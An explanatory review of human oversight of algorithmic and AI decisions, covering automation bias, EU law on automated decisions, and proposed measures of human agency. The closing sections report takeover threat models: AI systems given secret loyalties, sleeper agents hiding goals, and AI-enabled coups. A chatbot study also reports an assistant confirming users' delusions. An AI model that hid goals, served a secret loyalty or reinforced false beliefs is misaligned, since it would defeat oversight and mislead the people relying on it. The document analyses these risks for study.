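*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

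Doctors may be less easily swayed by AI in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which only some physicians had a chatbot's help. The researchers trained a program to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But if most of those assessments were right, a doctor who copied one could have written much the same note as a doctor who reached the same view independently.

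Warnings can help reviewers decide when to be sceptical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or fairly large.

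Three other language models produced the accuracy ratings. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so these three could give a wrong recommendation a green light. A reviewer who had learned to rely on the lights might examine that recommendation less carefully than she would without them.

Both trials put errors in half of the cases. But at the benefits office, only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, so a reviewer might approve dozens of correct ones in a row and stop looking closely before reaching an error.

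### How review can protect a bad system

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a weak reviewer can do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on how governments use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions that an algorithm makes alone, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green thinks most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can reliably spot an algorithm's errors.

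Human reviewers sometimes trust software too much. Police in London, for instance, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. But people can also override good advice. American judges have often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Giving these judges more freedom to disagree with the algorithm could make decisions less fair.

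One difficulty is that institutions usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Officials may accept an algorithm they distrust because someone will review it. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, finding that he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that if the score can never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion does not fix its flaws. He thinks officials should improve or stop using an algorithm they would not trust without frequent overrides.

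Review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible. New officers using the same system would have received equally bad matches.

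An agency can take credit for an algorithm's precision while denying responsibility for its errors. Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but described it as merely a "second opinion" when critics objected.

Green wants to keep people involved in decisions, but he wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that people can review it well, and to get public approval, before they use it. These requirements would have forced Detroit's police to defend the 96 percent error rate before anyone relied on a match.

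### When reviewers caught the errors

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than Green's argument suggests. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether someone should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score each case from 1 to 20, with higher scores for children at greater risk. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

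The county later discovered that some scores had been wrong because its software had sometimes failed to retrieve a family's information and entered zeros instead. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

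Suppose a neighbour reports that a child has been alone all night. The tool fails to count three earlier investigations of the family and shows a score of 6 instead of 15. A worker who has questioned the neighbour and read the family's file has two reasons to send an investigator despite the low score: the neighbour's account and the earlier investigations.

She also has information the tool lacks, because its score does not take the call into account. In the medical trial in Pakistan, the physicians and ChatGPT both worked from a written case, although the physicians could also consult their usual reference sources. The radiologists judged images they believed the AI had already analysed. A reviewer with no new information can disagree only if she interprets the same evidence better.

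The type of error may also matter. A missing record can produce a score that clearly doesn't fit the family's history, whereas the researchers in the medical trials put errors into otherwise plausible recommendations. The child welfare workers also had experience screening calls without a score, and the county expected them to weigh the score against other considerations.

This was an observational study, so it can't establish which of these differences mattered most. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, and many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. A correctly calculated score could still overstate or understate a child's danger, and the study doesn't show how well workers caught those errors.

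Green contrasts the Allegheny result with evidence that wrong algorithmic advice makes experts' judgments worse. These findings are compatible. The county's workers may have caught some errors because they had independent information, while a pathologist who sees only the image the software analysed may miss the software's errors.

Better explanations might make up for some of this disadvantage, though Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. The form of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percent more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 percent more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. Step-by-step reasoning may help a radiologist notice an error, but a model can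 also give convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

An institution can also have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, much as Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before consulting a model. Green considers this promising, but it takes longer because the reviewer has to consider the whole case instead of checking an answer. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 cases would take about 333 hours. The benefits office could use this method only for refusals, the decisions most likely to leave someone without an income. If the software recommended 200 refusals, reviewing them would take about 67 hours.

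### When does advice become a decision?

European law gives people more protection from an automated decision than from one that a person makes with advice from software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, so people do not have to object first. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person generally has a right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

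Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so institutions have a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If any human involvement were enough, a bank could avoid the rule by paying someone to approve every decision without examining it. The British data protection regulator has said that Article 22 still applies when a person merely rubber-stamps a decision, and European guidance also requires the reviewer's involvement to be more than a token gesture.

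A reviewer who often agrees with an algorithm may still be exercising judgment, although regulators also take frequent agreement as a sign that the algorithm is really deciding. At the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would agree with 950 of the 1,000 recommendations, because those 950 are correct. A careless reviewer could match that rate by reversing 50 at random, so a regulator would have to examine whether the reversals were justified to tell the two apart.

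The SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a different way around Article 22, in which one company produces a score and another makes the final decision. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not disclose exactly how it had calculated the score, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's highest court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend.

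The EU court relied on a German court's description of how banks handled consumers' loan applications in practice. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the EU court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain the logic of its score. The lender might not be able to explain the score either, because it had received only a number.

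If a German bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score probably counts as the decision, even though a loan officer signs each letter. The answer is less clear if the officer studies the applicants' accounts and refuses 60 of them, because the court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. The court also did not ban credit scoring. Michalsons notes that it sent the case back to the German court to decide whether an exception in national law allows the practice.

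Unlike Article 22, the EU's AI Act regulates human review even when software only gives advice. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system.

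An override button does not meet all of the article's requirements, but the article leaves institutions to work out many of the details. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the requirements into practical questions for employers, including whether more than one person reviews each case, how the system alerts reviewers to cases they may need to override, and whether its developers learn from the overrides. Joan's loan officer would benefit from similar rules, especially if the officer's corrections improved the model for the next plumber who applies.

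A reviewer's automation bias will be hard to prove in court. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that reviewers have to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, and people can disagree about what fairness requires. For example, a developer might consider its credit model fair because it approves equal shares of men and women, while a loan officer thinks fairness means treating people with equal repayment prospects alike. If it is unclear which standard she should apply, nobody can say which recommendations she should have rejected. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias.

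The EU has also postponed these duties. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The later date covers uses such as credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. High-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028. Bank customers in the EU can still rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment, but a bank whose officers make the final decisions does not have to meet Article 14's standards for their review until 2 December 2027.

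## How can influence over human agency be measured?

Influence over other people's choices has no standard unit, but researchers have measured parts of it, such as how few companies supply a market, how many outcomes a person can bring about, and whose agreement settles a decision. A regulator can check that a loan officer has signed every refusal at a bank, but can't tell from the signatures how much influence the officers have.

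### Market concentration

The most familiar of these measures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, comes from competition policy. It is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. Suppose lenders in Joan's country use three credit-scoring products, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market. The index is 50² + 30² + 20², or 3,800. It would be 10,000 if one product had the whole market, and close to zero if thousands of small vendors shared it. Under guidelines that American competition authorities issued in 2023, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

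Now suppose all three vendors build their products on the same underlying model. The index for products is still 3,800, but the index for underlying models is 10,000. A regulator who calculated only the product index would miss that one developer's update could change every lender's scores on the same day.

Neither figure measures influence over a decision. One lender may refuse everyone who scores below 620 while another treats the score as one factor among several, yet a sale to either adds the same amount to the vendor's market share. And the vendors may have adapted the shared model so differently that they reject different people, even though the index is 10,000.

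A low index can be just as misleading. Twenty lenders of equal size give an index of only 500. But if all of them refuse anyone whom a government database lists as a fraudster, the agency that runs the database can stop Joan from borrowing from any of them. The index doesn't measure this power, because the agency sells nothing and so has no market share. The rate of systemic rejection, which the pymetrics study calculated from real applications, is closer to what matters to Joan, though it doesn't show who caused the rejections.

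### How many outcomes can one person bring about?

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which starts with the person instead of the supplier. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes it as the capacity of the channel between a person's actions and what happens next. Engineers use channel capacity to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the action is the message sent, and the outcome is the message received. Empowerment is the most information the outcome could carry about the action, across all the ways the person might choose her actions.

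Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is enough information to answer one yes-or-no question. Suppose Joan can send the bank four different applications: for the full $15,000, for half of it, for a lease, or for a joint loan with her brother. If each leads to a different result, anyone who sees the result can work out which application she sent. Identifying one of four applications takes two yes-or-no questions, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the applications lead to the same loan and the other two to the same refusal, she has 1 bit. If the bank rejects all four, she has 0 bits, because her choice of application doesn't affect the result.

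Luck doesn't count as empowerment. If the bank approved half of all applications by lottery, Joan might well get a loan, but she would have 0 bits of empowerment. If one application had a 90 percent chance of success and another had a 10 percent chance, choosing between them would give her about half a bit.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good. If Joan can choose among four loans with different interest rates, her empowerment is 2 bits, even if she can't afford any of them. If all four choices lead to the same approval, it is 0 bits, even though she gets her van, unless the analyst also counts not applying as a choice. The result therefore depends on which actions and outcomes the analyst lists as separate.

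Heitzig and Potham want a measure more clearly connected to what people are trying to achieve. For each goal a person might have, they estimate her chance of attaining it, with a deduction for delay. They then raise each chance to a power greater than one, add the results and take the logarithm to base 2. They recommend squaring the chances, so her power in bits is log₂(c₁² + c₂² + …), where each c is her chance of attaining one goal.

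Joan might want to keep her old van, buy a new one, rent a workshop or hire an apprentice. She already has the old van, so her chance of keeping it is 1. If she were certain to get any of the other three she chose, the squared chances would add up to 4 and she would have 2 bits of power, the same as in the simple case of empowerment. If each of the other three had a 50 percent chance, the sum would be 1.75 and she would have about 0.8 bits. If every lender refused to finance any of them, she would have 0 bits. Because the chances are squared, one certain option counts as much as four options with a 50 percent chance each, which seems right for someone who has to plan a business.

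The two measures also differ in how they account for mistakes. Empowerment assumes that people make the best use of their options, while Heitzig and Potham's measure models how they really behave. Joan's comparison app showed her five loans out of forty. Suppose each of the forty suits a different need, and Joan is 20 times as likely to pick the loan she needs as any particular wrong one.

| Loans on the screen | Chance that Joan picks the right one, if it is there | Her power |
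|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 2.2 bits |

Heitzig and Potham derive a formula for the best number of loans to show, which is 19 under these assumptions. Joan has more power with some filtering than with none, but this app filters too much. A person who never made mistakes would always gain from a longer list. However, the measure gives every possible goal equal weight, so an app that showed 19 loans from lenders who pay it commission could score as well as one that showed the 19 cheapest.

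When Heitzig and Potham measure the combined power of a population, they give extra weight to the people with the least power. Suppose a bank has two customers, Joan and a property developer. At a moderate setting of the formula, their combined power is 1 bit if each has 2 bits, and slightly below zero if the developer has 4 and Joan has none. A simple average would be 2 bits in both cases. If each starts with 1 bit and Joan loses hers, no gain for the developer can make up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham admit that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they think the idea of minimal individual rights supports it.

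Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI systems, which would choose actions that increase people's power. Using it to audit a bank would be harder, because the auditor would have to model how every lender would respond to Joan, how Joan would respond to them, and what she might want. Whoever chooses the list of goals can influence the result, and Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking. Their published results come from proofs and very simple imagined situations. The measure also adds up individuals' power, so it would not show that the public had lost the ability to change its lending laws. Heitzig and Potham mention that it could include goals people pursue as a group, but they do not develop the idea.

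### What could a person still guarantee?

Both measures depend on how the AI system currently behaves. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) instead asks how well a person could do if she got the worst possible advice. The model also includes the share of her behaviour that follows the advice.

Suppose a loan officer who works alone decides 90 percent of cases correctly. Her bank introduces software that is right 95 percent of the time, and she comes to follow it automatically in 60 percent of cases. Her accuracy rises to 93 percent. But if the software started giving the wrong answer every time, she would be right only in the cases she still judged correctly herself, which are 36 percent of the total. The accuracy she can guarantee regardless of what the software does has therefore fallen from 90 percent to 36 percent.

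Oberman uses the worst case because he draws on a republican idea of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else could impose their will on her, even if they never do. People who care more about results will find this too strict, because the loan officer's guarantee falls just as far with an honest supplier as with a crooked one. A bank that has dealt with an honest supplier for ten years might still want the figure as a rough guide to what a faulty update could do.

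He rejects empowerment for this purpose because it can't be turned into a single figure for what the person has lost, compared with what she could have attained without the adviser. His own measure gives such a figure, but it compares her with her original, unassisted self and doesn't account for the possibility that her skills may fade.

Someone would still have to measure what share of the officer's decisions simply follow the software. Her rate of agreement with it is a poor substitute, since she may have reached the same answer on her own. She might also use a recommendation as a clue and form her own plan, as a driver offered a detour might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Oberman's model leaves out this response. A bank could get a better estimate by giving its officers practice files that contain wrong recommendations. If officers judge such files correctly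 without the software's advice but get many of them wrong with it, they are probably following the software in many of their real decisions too.

### Whose agreement settles the matter?

Collective decisions need a different kind of measure, because one person's options don't show who controls a committee or a parliament. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) bases its measures on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

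Suppose a five-person committee awards a city's small-business grants by majority vote. Any three members can approve a grant, and there are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The city then replaces some of the members with AI systems.

| Seats held by AI | Wholly human minimal coalitions | Mixed | Wholly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
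| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When AI systems hold two of the five seats, they have 40 percent of the votes, but nine of the ten possible three-vote majorities include at least one of them. The three people can outvote the AI systems if they all agree, while two AI systems that agree need only one person's vote. If AI systems hold three seats, the people can't approve anything without at least one AI vote. The change from two AI seats to three matters much more than the change from none to one, but counting seats would not show the difference.

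The table assumes that the AI members vote independently. If the city runs them all on the same model, they will often vote the same way, so two AI members would act more like one member with two votes. An auditor would therefore need the AI members' voting records as well as a list of who holds each seat.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three routes by which AI can erode collective agency. The first is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, as they do on this committee. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in decisions. If the city automated most of the work and cut the committee to three people, any two of them could approve a grant. The minimal coalitions would all be entirely human, so their composition would show no loss of human agency, but a decision would need the agreement of two people instead of three. In the table,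 the size of the minimal coalitions stays at three while their composition changes. An auditor who tracked only size or only composition would miss one of these changes. The third route is agenda control, which an AI system can exercise without a seat or a vote.

The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest measuring how far an institution is from this state. In the simplest version, the coalition has only one member, whom social choice theorists call a dictator. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses the term this way in its analysis of how groups combine their beliefs. But the description would also fit a committee of five people who can act only when they all agree, since the whole committee is then the only decisive coalition. Some people would call that the safest arrangement of all, so an auditor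 would have to look at who is in the coalition before warning that an institution is close to this state.

### Control without a seat

Counting seats can miss agenda control completely. Suppose all five members of the grants committee are human again, and they can fund only one project: a clinic, a library or a park. Two members prefer the clinic, then the library, then the park. Two others prefer the library, then the park, then the clinic. The fifth prefers the park, then the clinic, then the library.

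In head-to-head votes, the clinic beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats the park by four to one, and the park beats the clinic by three to two. Software that chooses which two projects the committee votes on can therefore pick the winner. The clinic wins if the software leaves out the park, the library wins if it leaves out the clinic, and the park wins if it leaves out the library. The members vote freely and honestly each time, and the committee still has ten minimal coalitions, all made up entirely of humans.

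Preferences don't always form a circle like this. If four of the five members put the clinic first, the software could stop it from winning only by leaving it off the list, and somebody would probably ask why it was missing. Agenda control is most powerful when opinion is divided or there are too many options for people to remember, as with the 600 applications that a filter cut to 60.

An auditor can include agenda control in the count by treating the filter as a member whose approval every project needs. Each of the ten minimal coalitions then consists of the filter and three people, so none is wholly human. If the committee can bring back any project the filter removed, and actually does so, the filter loses its veto and all ten coalitions are wholly human again. But the auditor has to know that the filter exists and needs a record of what it removed.

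Boudreaux told RAND that he and Moon are developing what they call agency audits, which would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Developers already assess whether a new model could contribute to a cyberattack or increase biological risks. An agency audit would also need to consider how the model is used, because the same software could have no vote on one committee and two votes on another.

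### How well do AI assistants support their users' agency?

Other research examines how chatbots treat their users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for six behaviours they believe support a user's agency: asking about missing information, going along with unusual values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, helping the user learn, and declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser.

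A language model wrote 500 test requests for each behaviour, in the voice of an imaginary user. Another model graded the replies by deducting points from a maximum of ten. In one test, a statistics student asks for help with a puzzling result but says she doesn't want the explanation directly. A reply that gives her the complete answer loses seven points. If it also asks no guiding questions, it loses another four and scores zero.

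Average scores were low to moderate, ranging from 24.2 percent for asking about missing information to 42.1 percent for respecting unusual values, such as those of a user who cares more about palindromes than money. When users asked for an important decision, the models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on leaving such decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 percent for xAI's. Anthropic's models had the best results overall, but their average of 25.1 percent for respecting unusual values was the lowest of any developer.

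Newer models weren't always more supportive of human agency. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent for keeping social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. This is good evidence that support for agency doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable, though the scores aren't a reliable guide to current products because developers have since replaced all of these models.

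Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to grade some of the replies. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the AI grader's agreement with the average human was 0.58. The typical person's agreement with the average of the other people was 0.32. The AI grader did reasonably well, but people disagree considerably about what supports agency. For example, an experienced user may find clarifying questions a nuisance and prefer a sensible guess. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise.

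Real conversations give better evidence of what happens to people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for situational disempowerment, which occurs when people have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time.

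A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. This category was the most common of the severe ones, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

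The rates were much higher for some subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health care and wellness had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. The figure for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations, was below 1 percent.

Some conversations showed signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, they had acted in a way that seemed to go against their values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

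When the researchers compared the AI's ratings with human ones, more than 95 percent were within one level of each other. That is a fairly loose test on a scale with only four levels, since an AI rating of "moderate" would count as agreement even if a person had rated the conversation "severe".

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got higher approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. If people tend to like conversations that leave them with less control, an institution can't use satisfaction surveys to measure agency.

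### Why results about chatbots don't carry over to banks

The user of a lending model is the bank, and the model could serve the bank perfectly while leaving Joan with no options. A model that scored 100 percent on HumanAgencyBench would ask the loan officer about missing information and leave the final decision to the officer. This would not help Joan if the officer had no time to answer the questions or no authority to lend below the cut-off.

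Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave people's circumstances out of their definition. They contend that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, Joan would not be disempowered even if every lender in the country refused her, as long as she understood her situation and acted on her own values. This makes sense for a study of conversations, since a chatbot usually doesn't control whether its user can get a loan. But a benefits agency decides whether a claimant gets paid, so a measure that ignored her circumstances would miss most of the agency's influence over her.

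Institutions also change how a model behaves. In HumanAgencyBench, one Claude model asked clarifying questions far more often than most models, but much less often after almost any addition to the request, including an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A bank would add pages of instructions, connect the model to its records and decide which answers trigger a refusal. The benchmark's requests were also single messages in English from imaginary users. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied came from people who had chosen to use a consumer chatbot, whereas a claimant who needs money for rent can't switch to another agency.

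Some of the findings are still useful to institutions. A caseworker who asks a chatbot whether to stop someone's benefit is in much the same position as a user who asks it to make an important decision. If the chatbot gives a polite caveat and then a firm recommendation, the caseworker may follow it. An agency could test its chatbot on 500 requests based on its own cases, with the agency's instructions and records in place. This would show how the chatbot answers, but the agency would still have to find out what its caseworkers do with the answers.

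### Which measures could an auditor use?

The measures differ in how much data they need, how easily an institution could manipulate them, and whether anyone has tried them on real decisions.

| Measure | Data needed | An easy way to manipulate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | Market shares, and the model behind each product | Define the market broadly, or count one model's brands separately | Long use in competition policy, where it measures markets and not decisions |
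| Empowerment and goal-based power | A person's possible actions or goals, and the chance of each outcome | Add trivial options, or list only goals that the system serves | Heitzig and Potham compare the two in theory and leave tests with real people to later work |
| What a person can guarantee | How well she decides alone, and how often she simply follows advice | Test her on unusually easy cases | Oberman gives proofs and a worked example |
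| Decisive coalitions | Who must agree to each decision, and who chooses the options | Give seats to people who approve everything | Moon and Boudreaux propose it, and the audits were still in development in June |
| HumanAgencyBench | Access to the assistant | Train the assistant on similar tests | 25 models, with simulated users |
| Conversation study | Private conversations on a large scale | Change which conversations count as severe | 1.5 million real conversations with one company's chatbot |

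The concentration index is the easiest measure to calculate because it needs no information about individual decisions, but it therefore provides little information about them. Identifying decisive coalitions is probably the most practical addition for a public body. Most agencies have written rules about who must approve what, so an auditor could draw up a first list of coalitions in a few days. Finding out whether those people actually make the decisions would take longer, because the auditor would have to examine their workload, how freely they can disagree and what information the software doesn't show them.

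Empowerment and goal-based power come closer to what people mean by having a choice, but nobody could calculate them for all of a country's borrowers. An auditor could try a smaller version by taking 200 real applications that a bank refused and running them through the model again, each time changing one thing the applicant could realistically have changed, such as the size of the loan. If none of the changes alters any result, the applicants have no influence over the decision. If asking for a smaller loan gets 60 of the 200 approved, the auditor can tell future applicants that doing so may help. The bank could manipulate this test by approving a few useless loans of $100, so the auditor should count only loans large enough for their purpose.

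Any of these numbers will become less reliable once an institution's reputation depends on it. A bank that must show frequent overrides can tell its officers to reverse a few decisions at random. Auditors can make manipulation harder by choosing the cases themselves, changing the tests each year and using several measures that are difficult to improve at the same time. Random reversals, for example, would raise the override rate but also lead to more wrong decisions.

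None of the measures in the table has yet passed the most relevant test, which is whether the score changes when people's real choices do. A benefits office could run such a test for six months. It would give a random half of the claimants it suspects of fraud two weeks' notice before stopping their payments, along with the name of a caseworker authorized to correct their records. Those claimants would have more agency than the other half, so a measure that gave both groups the same score would be of little use for auditing benefits offices.

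## Could people lose influence they cannot regain?

A benefits office that gives claimants too little say can change its procedures next year. Losing influence is far more serious if people cannot get it back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole, even if AI improves slowly and nobody is trying to take power. Their argument rests on four main premises:

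1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, consent and participation.
2. AI will do more of what institutions need people for, so institutions will need people less.
3. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture will reinforce one another.
4. People who have lost influence in all three will have few means of winning it back.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction.

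### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People deliberately influence institutions by voting, boycotting and striking. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' everyday dependence on people may matter even more, though it is easy to overlook. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

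States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education to build their economies, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. By contrast, governments that rely on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens.

This is reasonable evidence that being needed gives people influence, but they may keep that influence when they are needed less. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of exporting it, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them.

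The premise that AI will greatly reduce the need for people is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, leaving them less other work to move into. The labour share has held steady, so it gives no sign that this has begun. But in their paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse later, so even rising wages would not rule out a later collapse.

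Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and purchases. A general strike that halves those taxes costs it $40 billion. If taxes on AI companies' profits later provide $80 billion and taxes on people's wages and purchases provide only $20 billion, the same strike costs $10 billion.

People could lose influence without getting poorer. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of an economy worth $100 billion, and AI triples the economy but cuts wages' share to 20 percent. Workers still earn $60 billion, but because their share of income is smaller, companies have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

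### Would one loss lead to others?

A company that replaces its workers with AI can use some of the savings to lobby against AI taxes and advertise the benefits of automation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which for decades spent money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

Fixing a loss in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they depend on the government for that income, while the government depends less on them for revenue.

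Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Movements that ruin their followers' lives have tended to run out of followers. If AI systems wrote and spread such a movement's material, it might survive with few human supporters and do more harm.

The tobacco example supports the claim that economic power can turn into political power. It also shows that people can correct the problem, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising for them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes. No state has yet managed without either, so there is no historical evidence on whether people could still correct one that did. The claims that losses will compound and become hard to reverse are therefore forecasts too.

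### A coup needs someone to plan it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a faster way for people to lose influence, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers with robots that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to her and have them build the same loyalty into later systems, including ones the army buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a coup or hack military robots.

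In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots might carry out an illegal order.

This is also mostly a forecast. Researchers have built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. That shows secret loyalties are possible, but not that anyone could conceal them from an army's tests. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such coups would require AI far more capable than what existed then, including robots that could fully replace soldiers.

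Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, because managers who replace staff with AI may only want to cut costs. An AI-enabled coup requires someone to plan it, so other people might discover the plan and stop it. But gradual automation could make a coup easier, because a leader would have fewer people to win over if the government had already replaced most of its officials to save money. Forethought thinks such a leader might stay in power indefinitely, because they could replace even their closest supporters with AI.

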